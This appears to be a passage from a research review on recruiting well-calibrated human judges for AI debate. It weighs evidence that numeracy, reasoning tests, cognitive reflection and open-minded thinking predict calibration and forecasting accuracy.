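Someone with k = 1 reads the scale evenly. To someone with k = 0.5, a stated 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1, feels like odds of only 2 to 1, or 67%. So they say 80% when they feel 67% sure, and 90% when they feel 75% sure. They read 50% and 100% correctly but are overconfident in between.

If less numerate people distort the scale like this, plotting their stated confidence against the share of answers they get right should give a curve. Winman and colleagues measured how much departures from a straight line added to each person's calibration error. Of all their calibration measures, this one had the strongest relationship with numeracy (β = −0.35). But a separate test for the predicted curve was only just significant.

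Another of their results points the same way. After the quiz, they asked people how many of the 100 statements they had judged correctly. The average guess was 51, when the true average was 67, and numeracy did not significantly predict the size of the error. If numerate people simply knew themselves better, they should have been better at this too. Their advantage appeared only when they had to put a probability on each answer. (The low guesses may partly reflect people forgetting that they would get about half right by chance, so this is not a clean test.)

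The scale explanation would be good news for debate. A person who says 80% when they mean 67% still sorts claims equally well, just as judge C sorted them as well as judge B. A researcher who knew how a judge distorts the scale could correct the judge's probabilities instead of rejecting the judge. But because the distortion doesn't affect sorting, using the scale evenly can't do much to improve resolution.

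Numerate people may also be better at working out what evidence implies, as in the parcel problem. This can't explain the Uppsala results, because nobody needs arithmetic to compare the areas of France and Costa Rica. The skill probably matters more when the evidence consists of numbers, as in the drug trial. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* concludes that numeracy and general ability help people with problems like the parcel one, but that even able people usually do badly on them.

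People can also know a rule of probability and still break it. Two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is on its own, yet Winman and colleagues found that participants rated a pair of claims as more probable than one of the two about half the time. More numerate people did this slightly less, but still often. This could be a serious problem in debate, where an answer may depend on several subclaims all being true.

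Ghazal and colleagues favor a third explanation, that numerate people think harder and check their own answers. They argue that nearly everyone in their highly educated samples could do the sums, so arithmetic alone can't account for the differences. They also cite an earlier study of choices between gambles, in which fewer than 5% of participants calculated the average payoff. Participants who chose better came up with more reasons and looked at the choice in more ways. But thinking longer doesn't necessarily improve calibration, because people often use the time to look for evidence that they were right.

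All three explanations may be partly true, since numeracy tests measure several skills at once. In *Individual Differences in Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Liberali, Reyna, Furlan and colleagues (2012) gave students numeracy questions and problems that tempt people into errors about probability, in two studies with 259 and 190 participants. Different parts of numeracy, including calculation, reasoning about proportions, a grasp of relative size and the monitoring of one's own thinking, predicted different errors. They also found that objective tests and self-rating scales don't measure quite the same thing. A single numeracy score therefore can't show which skill is responsible. They also studied errors in reasoning rather than calibration.

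Math anxiety may also affect calibration. In the sudoku experiments, people with more math anxiety were less confident, but they solved so many fewer puzzles that they were still more overconfident. When letters replaced the digits, math anxiety no longer predicted confidence, puzzles solved or overconfidence once the researchers accounted for other traits. So the presence of numbers alone might make a person worse at judging their own answers.

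Numeracy may also help indirectly, by making it easier to learn how science works. Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, had 342 students read two news reports about correlations, including one between watching television and dementia. The students judged whether each report had described a cause, which neither had, and rated their confidence. They were overconfident by 29 points on average. Numeracy correlated with overconfidence at only −0.12, and this link was mediated by scores on a test of scientific reasoning, which correlated with overconfidence at −0.28. The overconfidence scores are very noisy because each student answered only two questions. Still, the task resembles judging the subclaims in the caffeine review more than a geography quiz does, and the results suggest that a judge of scientific claims needs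 to understand research as well as numbers.

### Training numeracy

None of these studies can show that numeracy itself improves judgment, because numerate people differ from others in many ways. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (*The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, 2021) tried to test whether it does by changing people's numeracy. They randomly assigned online participants to practice either quickly estimating sums and differences or a memory task with no numbers, in six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. The main analysis covers the 321 people who finished.

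Afterwards, the arithmetic group did slightly better on word problems about probabilities and percentages, though not on plain arithmetic. They also gave more consistent answers about risk. It is inconsistent, for example, to say that someone is more likely to break into your home and steal something than to steal something from you at all. Under one scoring method, the rate of inconsistency was 33% after arithmetic practice and 42% after memory practice, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant under a second method.

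This is some evidence that numeracy makes people's probabilities more consistent with each other. The evidence is weak because fewer than half of those assigned to training finished. Chesney and colleagues had also planned to use two other judgment tasks, but dropped them because numeracy didn't predict performance on them as expected. Consistent probabilities can also be badly calibrated, as when someone gives every coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails. Chesney and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so practice with feedback on one's own probabilities, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found to work, is probably still the better way to train judges.

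### Weaker results in the tournaments

Numeracy correlated with forecasting accuracy at only 0.09 in the Good Judgment Project. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation was 0.15 in the first season and 0.28 in the second. At these correlations, someone in the more numerate half of forecasters would have about a 53%, 55% and 59% chance, respectively, of being in the more accurate half. General ability may explain some of the link between numeracy and accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and numeracy correlated at 0.46 with scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, in Uppsala.

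These figures are consistent with the Uppsala study, because accuracy depends on resolution as well as calibration. Suppose numeracy correlates at −0.33 with calibration error, as it did in Uppsala, and is uncorrelated with resolution. If calibration error accounts for a tenth of the variance in forecasters' Brier scores and is uncorrelated with the rest, numeracy would correlate with those scores at only about −0.10 (−0.33 × √0.1). So numeracy could be a useful guide to calibration even if it barely predicts Brier scores in a tournament.

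Forecasting also depends on things a numeracy test doesn't measure, such as effort. A diligent person with average numeracy could easily beat a careless person who is good with numbers.

The tournaments' results probably differ partly because of who took part. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were a select group, while the online workers in the second season of the Hybrid competition were more varied. Those workers also answered about four times as many questions each as the first season's volunteers, so luck affected their scores less. Either difference could help explain why the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.28.

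A test limited to the part of numeracy that forecasters use might predict accuracy better. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure coherence, meaning how consistent a person's probabilities are with one another. They cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. Coherence would be worth testing separately in judges who have to combine several subclaims into one answer, especially since even the numerate people in Uppsala often rated two claims together as more likely than one of them alone.

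## Fluid intelligence, cognitive reflection and short test batteries

Numeracy tests partly measure general reasoning ability, so a recruiter might prefer to test that ability directly. In the forecasting tournaments, scores on reasoning tests correlated modestly with accuracy, at about 0.15 to 0.30. A newer project gave people many short reasoning tests and found that the combined score correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.7. Both figures can be right, because the projects recruited different people and asked for different kinds of forecast.

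### Matrices, number series and the bat and ball

The best-known test of fluid intelligence is Raven's matrices, in which each item is a grid of shapes with one missing. The test-taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. For example, the shapes might gain a dot from left to right and darken from top to bottom. Number series tests also require finding a pattern. In the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, the gaps grow by one each time, so the next number is 18.

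Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. The most famous problem used to test it asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) put this problem to a diverse sample of about 1,400 American adults, and 78% said 10 cents while only 14% got it right.

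The Cognitive Reflection Test also measures numeracy, because problems such as the bat-and-ball problem require some arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters counted five published studies that analyzed which test items correlate, and in four of them the reflection problems grouped with ordinary numeracy questions.

### Checking an answer or working it out

Some earlier research found that people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test also had more accurate confidence. People who question their first answer may also question how sure they are, or they may just be better with numbers, and numerate people state better probabilities.

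Sinayev and Peters separated the two explanations by looking at which wrong answers people gave. Someone who gives the tempting answer, 10 cents, has failed to check it, while someone who says 1 cent has avoided the tempting answer but miscalculated. They gave each person a reflection score, the share of problems on which the person avoided the tempting answer, and a calculation score, the share of those problems that the person got right. A person who gives one tempting answer, one correct answer and one other wrong answer scores 2/3 for reflection and 1/2 for calculation.

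Calculation was an obstacle, since more than a third of the 22% who didn't answer 10 cents still got the problem wrong.

Sinayev and Peters's second study used data from 1,478 members of an American survey panel. Participants answered reflection problems and took a numeracy test. They also judged whether 14 statements were true, such as that Amman is the capital of Jordan, and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. Sinayev and Peters calculated the absolute difference between each person's average confidence and the share they got right. This difference was smaller for more numerate people, but not for people with higher reflection scores.

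The pattern was similar when the researchers averaged this gap with six other measures of poor judgment, such as inconsistent estimates of risk. After they controlled for age, gender, education, income and a set of non-numerical intelligence tests, reflection made a small, borderline contribution, which disappeared once they added calculation. Numeracy still helped to predict who did well, but all the predictors together explained only 7% of the variance.

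This isn't strong evidence that reflection is irrelevant to calibration. The reflection score in the second study came from only three problems, and a 14-statement quiz measures calibration poorly, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. Inattentive people also distort the score, because someone who types numbers at random will rarely give the tempting wrong answer and so looks highly reflective. Removing 18 people whose numeracy answers suggested inattention, such as 10 or 100 for most questions, made little difference to the results, but Sinayev and Peters warn that such people could distort the results much more in a lower-quality online sample.

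Numeracy did predict better confidence on the same short quiz, though, so a recruiter with time for only one of the two tests should probably choose numeracy. Another drawback of the original reflection problems is that they have appeared in newspapers, radio shows and college courses, and people who have seen them before do better.

### Reasoning tests in the tournaments

In the Good Judgment Project, people with higher scores on Raven's matrices made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation was 0.15 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.14 for a longer version of it. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlations were 0.15 for matrices, 0.15 for number series and 0.20 for cognitive reflection. In the second season, the correlation for number series was 0.30.

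Combining a few tests helped only a little. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 409 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had worked alone, and averaged each person's scores on up to four tests: numeracy, cognitive reflection, Raven's matrices and a commercial test of abstract reasoning. The average correlated with accuracy at 0.27. Using only the numeracy and cognitive reflection tests, which are free, the correlation was 0.28.

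Even so, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that, of all the psychological measures they reviewed, tests of fluid intelligence correlated most strongly and consistently with accuracy. All these correlations are with accuracy, not calibration. In the Uppsala study, numeracy predicted calibration better than Raven's matrices did.

### Twenty scores for each person

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a much larger battery of tests. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) analyzed its results in two groups. The first was a pilot group of 170 people recruited through Facebook. Each person took tests that produced 20 scores, covering matrices, number series, vocabulary, numeracy, graph reading and several kinds of probability judgment. In a separate session, they all answered the same 15 forecasting questions.

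The average of each person's 20 scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.70. A statistical model that gave more weight to the more informative tests raised the correlation only to 0.71. The result held in a larger sample when the researchers repeated the study about eight months later with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions. The correlation was about 0.67, even when they scored the new participants with the model fitted only to the pilot data.

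At a correlation of 0.67, someone in the better half on the tests has about a 73% chance of being in the more accurate half of forecasters. But the full battery takes about 103 minutes, so Merkle and colleagues also looked at shorter versions. In the pilot group, they found:

| Tests | Approximate time | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect only | a few minutes | above 0.5 |
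| Denominator neglect, cognitive reflection, Berlin numeracy, vocabulary and number series | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same, plus matrices and abstract reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| All 20 scores | 103 minutes | 0.70 |

The researchers chose the tests in the 17-minute set by how much information each test gave per minute about a person's general level on the whole battery. Choosing instead the tests that happened to correlate best with accuracy would have inflated the 0.61 figure.

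This way of choosing favors tests that resemble the rest of the battery, so it could exclude one that measures something different but useful. That may be why general-knowledge calibration and impossible questions appeared uninformative. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected tests could still be informative about forecasting.

The pilot also suggests that a good predictor of accuracy may predict calibration poorly. Calibration on the general-knowledge quiz correlated at 0.21 with matrices, 0.14 with cognitive reflection and about 0.23 with denominator neglect. The quiz was short, which would weaken all three correlations. Its correlation with the Berlin Numeracy Test was 0.05, which seems to conflict with the Uppsala results. But the Berlin test also correlated at only 0.12 with matrices in the pilot, compared with 0.48 in the study that introduced it. It was designed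 for educated people and may have been too hard for many of these participants.

### Coins and colored balls

The task that did so well on its own measures denominator neglect, the habit of looking at how many of something there are while ignoring the total. People choose between two lotteries containing gold and silver coins, and should pick the one with the higher proportion of gold (Helmer 2026, *Denominator Neglect*).

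Suppose one lottery has 10 coins, of which 2 are gold, and another has 400 coins, of which 60 are gold. The small lottery is better, because 20% of its coins are gold, compared with 15% in the large one, but the large one can look better at a glance because it has more gold coins. The Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, the software that runs the tests, sets 48 choices and by default allows five seconds for each. The lottery with more gold coins is the right choice in only half of them, so always picking it earns half marks.

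The arithmetic is easy, but someone who makes this mistake may also be impressed by 60 successful cases without asking how many cases there were in total.

Another task tests Bayesian updating, which means changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. One box holds 60 blue balls and 40 red, and another holds 40 blue and 60 red. The computer picks a box and draws five balls from it, showing each one and putting it back before the next draw. After each draw, people use a slider to judge which box the balls are coming from.

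Both boxes are equally likely at first, so the odds that it is the mostly blue one are 1 to 1. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from that box (60/40), so each blue ball multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each red ball divides them by 1.5. Suppose the balls are blue, blue, red, blue, blue:

| Ball drawn | Odds that the box is mostly blue | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
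| Blue | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Red | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Blue | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Blue | 3.38 to 1 | 77% |

In a harder version, people give the probability that the *next* ball will be blue. After these five draws, the correct answer is only about 55%, because even the mostly blue box gives a red ball 40% of the time (0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4 ≈ 0.55).

Helmer's *Bayesian Update* (2026) reanalyzed the project's data and found that scores on the easier version of the Bayesian updating task correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.44. Some of this overlaps with denominator neglect. After removing the part of accuracy that the best denominator-neglect items could predict, Bayesian updating still correlated with the rest at 0.29, so the two tasks measure partly different skills.

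### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The battery was a step towards a practical test that takes about an hour, which Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues describe in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint last revised in November 2025. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. It explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on other forecasts, a correlation of about 0.87, which is far higher than any found in the tournaments.

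The forecasting questions seem to matter more than the reasoning tasks. In the larger study, all 20 reasoning scores together achieved a correlation of 0.67, which explains only 45% of the variance. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, analyzed 1,147 people from the same project and found that accuracy on some forecasting questions explained 66% of the variance in accuracy on others. The two shares can't be added together because they overlap: people who reason well also forecast well. If 66% is about right for the questions in the final test, the reasoning tasks raise the total by only about 9 points.

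The big advantage of the reasoning tasks is that a computer can score them immediately. The forecasting questions take only a few minutes to answer, but nobody can score them until the outcomes are known. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, reproduces one that asked about US food price inflation in May 2024. A recruiter in a hurry would have to rely on the reasoning tasks, and therefore on a figure closer to 45% than 75%.

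*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) predict forecasting accuracy even among people with similar scores on traditional intelligence tests. Forecasting well therefore seems to depend on skill with probability as well as general intelligence.

### Why 0.2 and 0.7 can both be right

A battery of 20 scores should beat a single test, but the number of scores explains little of the difference between the two projects, because the denominator neglect test alone did about twice as well in the newer project as the four-test average did in the Good Judgment Project.

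A bigger reason is range restriction. If everyone in a group has a similar score on a test, the test can't do much to explain why some of them forecast better than others. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would probably correlate only weakly with accuracy. If selection depends directly on the test score, and the scores follow a bell curve, the new correlation is:

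r(selected) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the spread of test scores in the selected group divided by their spread in the population. u is about 0.60 in the top half of the population and about 0.47 in the top fifth. So the correlation of 0.61 for the 17-minute set would fall to about 0.42 in the top half and 0.34 in the top fifth.

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who matched MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, may well have been that highly selected. If so, range restriction alone could account for most of the drop from 0.61 to 0.27. Range restriction may also help explain why the correlation for number series was twice as high among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's paid online workers as among its volunteers, though the workers also answered more questions each.

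Luck in the accuracy scores also matters, and how much depends on the forecast format. Suppose people are forecasting the price of a US dollar in rubles at the end of next month. In the format that tournaments normally use, they divide 100% between ranges such as 85 to 90 and 90 to 95. In the newer project's main format, they instead give five values, called quantiles. The first is a value that they think the outcome has a 5% chance of not exceeding, and the others do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The score depends on how far each value is from the outcome, with a bigger penalty if the outcome falls on the side of the value that the person thought less likely.

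Zhu and colleagues had the same people use both formats. Accuracy in one survey correlated with accuracy in another at 0.58 for quantile forecasts but only 0.26 for probability forecasts. They used simulations to show how this can happen. When the outcome is unsurprising, nearly everyone gets a similar score for their probabilities. When it is very surprising, a bad forecaster who put almost all their probability on an unlikely range can get the best score by luck.

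Noise like this limits how well any test can do:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of the accuracy score)

A test that correlated at 0.8 with real forecasting skill would correlate at about 0.61 with the quantile scores (0.8 × √0.58) but at only about 0.41 with the probability scores (0.8 × √0.26). Longer tournaments reduce the noise by averaging over more questions. In the Good Judgment Project, accuracy on one random half of a person's questions correlated at about 0.74 with accuracy on the other half, so noise can't explain much of the low correlations there. Noise probably matters more for the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which people answered an average of only 14 questions each.

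Everyone in the newer project also answered the same questions, whereas tournament forecasters chose their own, but this probably helped only a little. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite another study in which everyone forecast the same 11 events. Accuracy in that study correlated at 0.34 with number series scores and at 0.28 with both numeracy and cognitive reflection.

The questions may have mattered more. All the questions in the newer project were about time series, which are quantities measured repeatedly, such as prices and exchange rates. Someone who extends the past values sensibly will usually do fairly well, and that is much like completing a number series. Predicting whether Bashar al-Assad will still be president in a month is a different sort of problem. Effort probably also mattered more in the tournaments, since people could keep revising their forecasts for months.

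The quantile format also tests reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that some people gave their five values in the wrong order, for example with a higher value at 25% than at 50%, which suggests that they hadn't understood the task. Reasoning tests would predict who gets confused like this, but people who are confused by the format can still have good judgment about the future.

Careless people can raise the correlation too. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the tests and make terrible forecasts. Setti and colleagues discuss some forecasts that missed by more than nine standard deviations of the quantity's past values. Suppose a test correlates with accuracy at 0.2 among attentive people, but one person in ten is careless and does 2.5 standard deviations worse than the rest on both. The correlation for the whole group would then be about 0.49. Nobody knows how much of the 0.67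 comes from careless people, but an attention check could remove many of them without any test of reasoning.

The tournament figures are therefore probably a better guide than 0.7 for a group of educated, motivated candidates. The 75% figure may also not apply to people who state probabilities instead of quantiles. In Zhu and colleagues' data, earlier accuracy explained 66% of the variance in later accuracy for quantile forecasts but only 17% for probability forecasts.

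### Sorting the weak from the average

Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests measure people below the average more precisely than people above it. One likely reason is that good reasoners get most of the easier items right, so their scores bunch near the top. The researchers also capped each test's score at the best score in the pilot, so anyone who later did better would get no extra credit.

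Their proposed solution is adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each person's next test based on their results so far. When they simulated this with the pilot data, nearly everyone got the tests in a similar order, so they suggest that a fixed order might do just as well. The best quick tests for picking out the top 10% were mostly the same as those for average people, perhaps with Berlin numeracy added.

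The forecasts show a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that people who had been accurate in earlier surveys later got good scores that were close together, while the scores of less accurate people varied much more. This left less difference among good forecasters for a test to predict.

This makes it harder to interpret a striking finding in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters may be less rare than they seemed. Or the questions may mostly reward sensible extrapolation, which could leave the best forecasters little room to stand out, especially in a short test with no time for research.

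Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, compared with a quarter of all test-takers. A recruiter who accepted only the top quarter would therefore find superforecasters much more often than by choosing at random, but would reject a third of them.

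## Actively open-minded thinking and related thinking styles

A judge who reasons well can still use that skill to defend a mistaken first impression, so a recruiter might also want to know how willing candidates are to change their minds. Psychologists measure this with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking. In experiments, people who scored high looked at more evidence before answering and did better as a result, but in the forecasting tournaments, similar questionnaires barely predicted accuracy. There is little direct evidence on whether any of these questionnaires predict calibration.

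### What the questionnaires measure

The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea of actively open-minded thinking. In his account, people who think this way weigh new evidence against a belief they favor, spend enough time on a problem before giving up, and consider other people's opinions carefully when forming their own. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, measured this thinking style with seven statements that people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One is "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Others are scored in reverse, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" and "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions."

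Baron chose and edited these statements from a much longer questionnaire by Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In their 1997 work, Stanovich and West had combined several existing scales by adding up scores for flexible thinking and openness to ideas and values, then subtracting scores for dogmatism and for seeing the world in absolute categories.

Several other traits sound similar to actively open-minded thinking. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of hard thinking, but people can use that thinking to defend what they already believe. Need for closure is the wish to reach a conclusion quickly and avoid ambiguity, so open-minded people should have less of it. Intellectual humility means recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, which doesn't always lead people to try to learn more. Openness to experience is a broad personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, so someone can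 have adventurous tastes in music and still be dogmatic about politics.

These traits overlap only partly. In Haran and colleagues' first study, open-mindedness correlated at 0.36 with need for cognition and 0.23 with openness to experience. Among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, it correlated at −0.20 with need for closure.

### Looking again before answering

Haran and colleagues ran three online studies to test whether open-minded people make better estimates and, if so, why. In the first, 183 American adults each did four tasks. In each task, a jumble of objects, such as 47 balls in four colors, appeared on the screen for four seconds. Participants could look as many times as they liked, and the objects were rearranged each time. They then guessed which type of object was most common, rated their confidence in the guess, and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total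 number of objects.

People looked nearly six times on average, and those who looked more often made better guesses (a correlation of 0.42). Open-minded people looked more often and did better on both questions. Scores for open-mindedness explained 3% of the variance in correct guesses and 8% of the variance in how often the range contained the total (correlations of about 0.18 and 0.28). Need for cognition, grit and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test didn't predict performance.

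A mediation analysis suggested that open-minded people guessed better because they looked more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of looks, open-mindedness no longer significantly predicted correct guesses, and its link with accurate ranges was weaker.

The second study tested this explanation by taking away the choice. Haran and colleagues randomly assigned 220 new participants to see the objects two, five or eight times:

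| Times shown | Correct guesses | Average confidence | 80% ranges that contained the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 56% | 41% |
| 5 | 72% | 64% | 41% |
| 8 | 71% | 70% | 37% |

Open-mindedness no longer predicted performance on either question. Haran and colleagues conclude that open-minded people had done better in the first study because they gathered more information, not because they used it better. That would be a worry for debate, where the debaters choose most of what the judge sees.

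The conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Judging from the reported figures, no trait correlated with performance more strongly than about 0.11, but a sample of 220 people is too small to distinguish that reliably from the correlation of 0.18 for correct guesses in the first study. Participants also had no earlier opinion to defend about how many balls were blue, as Haran and colleagues point out, so the study couldn't test whether open-minded people respond better to evidence against their beliefs.

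In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. Before each prediction they could ask for up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injured players, and they asked for about two on average. Open-minded people asked for more facts, and their predictions more often matched what the facts suggested.

That helped only when the facts pointed to the right team. In six games, the team with the better record won, and open-minded people predicted more of those games correctly. In the other four, the weaker team won. People who had asked for more facts did much worse on these upsets (a correlation of −0.50), and open-minded people did slightly worse, though that result fell just short of significance. A rough calculation from these figures gives a correlation of only about 0.1 between open-mindedness and accuracy over all ten games.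 Careful use of evidence is still the right policy when upsets are the exception, but a debater who can choose misleading facts could make upsets much more common.

### Calibration in the three studies

Haran and colleagues describe open-minded people as both more accurate and better calibrated, but their evidence on calibration is weaker. In the first study, people were 69% confident in their guesses on average and got 72% right, so they were not overconfident overall. Those who looked more often had a slightly smaller gap between confidence and accuracy (r = −0.17). Open-mindedness correlated with looking at only about 0.25, so if it affected the gap only through extra looks, its correlation with the gap would be about −0.04 (0.25 × −0.17).

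The ranges are better evidence. People were supposed to be 80% sure of each range, but only 52% of the ranges contained the right number. More open-minded people came closer to 80%. This was probably because they knew more, since the ranges from people who looked more often were about as wide as everyone else's but better placed.

In the football study, open-minded people were less overconfident about the six games that the better team won, but no trait predicted overconfidence on the upsets. The first result is a misleading measure of calibration because it leaves out the upsets. Suppose someone gives the better team a 60% chance in each of ten games, and six of those teams win. This person is perfectly calibrated, but they would look underconfident by 40 points on the six wins, because they got every one right, and overconfident by 60 points on the four upsets. Anyone who usually backs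 the better team will look less overconfident on the games that the better team won.

More evidence can also raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy. In the second study, this happened between five and eight viewings, when confidence rose by six points. The participants were underconfident, so the increase improved their calibration, but it would worsen calibration in a group that was already overconfident.

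### Rating arguments on disputed issues

Stanovich and West designed a task that looks much more like judging a debate. In *Reasoning Independently of Prior Belief and Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (1997), they first asked students how much they agreed with claims about social and political issues. The students then read short exchanges on the same issues. A fictional character, Dale, gave an opinion and a reason for it, a critic objected, and Dale replied. The students had to accept the stated facts as true and rate how strong Dale's reply was, whatever they thought of his opinion.

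Suppose Dale wants to ban cars from city centers because they cause most of the accidents there. The critic answers that buses cause most of them, and Dale replies that cars are also noisy. Even a student who wants the ban should rate this reply as weak, because it doesn't deal with the objection.

Stanovich and West compared the students' ratings with those of experts in reasoning. For each student separately, they estimated how much weight the student gave to the quality of the reply and to their own opinion:

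student's rating = constant + a × experts' rating + b × student's agreement with Dale

A student with a large *a* can tell strong replies from weak ones, while a student with a large *b* favors replies from their own side. Students with a larger *a* tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability and to be more open-minded. Open-mindedness still helped predict *a* after Stanovich and West controlled for cognitive ability.

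This result is more relevant to debate than the one about colored balls, because the students had opinions to set aside. But *a* is closer to resolution than to calibration. The students gave no probabilities, and a student who rated every reply one point too high could still have a perfect *a*, because the constant would absorb the error.

The instructions may also have mattered. Stanovich and West later studied more than 1,400 students without telling them to set their own position aside (*Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, 2007). They compared, for example, how smokers and nonsmokers rated a factual claim about smoking. People tended to favor the answer that suited them, and this bias was hardly any weaker among students who were more open-minded or more intelligent. So open-minded people may be better at ignoring their opinions when someone asks them to, but not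 when no one does. A lab that recruits them as judges should probably still give them that instruction before every debate.

### Weak results in the tournaments

Tournament forecasters could look up as much as they wanted, so Haran and colleagues' findings suggest that the open-minded ones should have done well. The correlations were small:

| Tournament | Forecasters | Reliability of the questionnaire | Correlation with accuracy |
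|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 743 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first season | 326 | 0.64 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second season | 547 | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

(Positive numbers mean that open-minded people were more accurate. The ranges appear because Himmelstein and colleagues scored accuracy in three ways.)

In the Good Judgment Project, open-mindedness was about as weak a predictor as numeracy, but it was the only one of Mellers and colleagues' three thinking-style measures that significantly predicted accuracy. Need for closure was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the first season of the Hybrid competition, need for cognition did about as well as open-mindedness, at 0.14 to 0.17.

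### The trait or the questionnaire

Open-mindedness may not matter much for forecasting, or the questionnaires may measure it poorly. Reliability, in the table above, measures how consistently people answer the different items on a scale, from 0 to 1. On a reliable scale, people who agree that everyone should revise their beliefs will mostly disagree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Reliability was 0.24 for the paid workers in the second season, which means their answers were barely consistent.

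Such noise lowers correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the second season's results. If nothing else had changed, the fall in reliability from 0.64 to 0.24 would have reduced a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.09 (0.15 × √(0.24/0.64)). The actual correlations were lower, though chance could account for the remaining drop. It is also unclear why the questionnaire was so unreliable with these workers. They can't all have been clicking at random, because their number series and numeracy tests had reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.66.

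Noise explains even less in the Good Judgment Project, where both the questionnaire and the accuracy scores were fairly reliable. Correcting for the noise in both would raise the correlation only from 0.10 to about 0.13. A bigger problem may have been that nearly everyone claimed to be open-minded. The average score was 5.9 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4. If scores in the general population were spread twice as widely, the same underlying relationship would give a correlation of about 0.20.

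The statements themselves may also be at fault. All seven in Haran and colleagues' version are about how people *ought* to think or what counts as good thinking, not what the respondent does. A respondent can easily agree that people should revise their beliefs without revising their own.

How people revise their forecasts is related to how accurate they are. Atanasov (2021) described a study in which he and his colleagues used more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament to measure separately how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it each time, and how often they entered the same number again. People who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of Good Judgment Project data, the frequency of changes correlated with accuracy on a separate set of questions at 0.32, and the size of changes correlated with error at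 0.45.

Scores on the open-mindedness questionnaire were almost unrelated to either habit (correlations of −0.01 and 0.08), so forecasters who endorsed changing one's mind were not noticeably more likely to do it. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore advise anyone looking for open-minded forecasters to give more weight to how often people update than to how they describe themselves.

But updating isn't a pure measure of open-mindedness. People who follow the news closely revise their forecasts more often, and people whose first forecast was good don't need to move it far. An open-minded person with little spare time could look stubborn. Still, a recruiter who wants to know whether judges respond to arguments could ask them for a probability after each speech in a practice debate, instead of asking whether they value good arguments.

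Open-mindedness may also be partly teachable. Haran and colleagues cite an eight-month course by Baron and others that aimed to make students less prone to bias, and another course that taught students to look for arguments on both sides of an issue. Both improved students' thinking, but Haran and colleagues left to future research whether such a course would improve students' forecasts.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

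The most famous claim about thinking style and prediction comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. A hedgehog might explain every war as a struggle over resources, while a fox would use a different mix of causes for each war and expect some of these explanations to be wrong.

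Tetlock found that foxes were better calibrated and less overconfident. The correlation between fox-like thinking and calibration was about 0.35 (Atanasov and Himmelstein also give it as 0.30). This is more encouraging for a recruiter interested in calibration than any result from the open-mindedness questionnaires.

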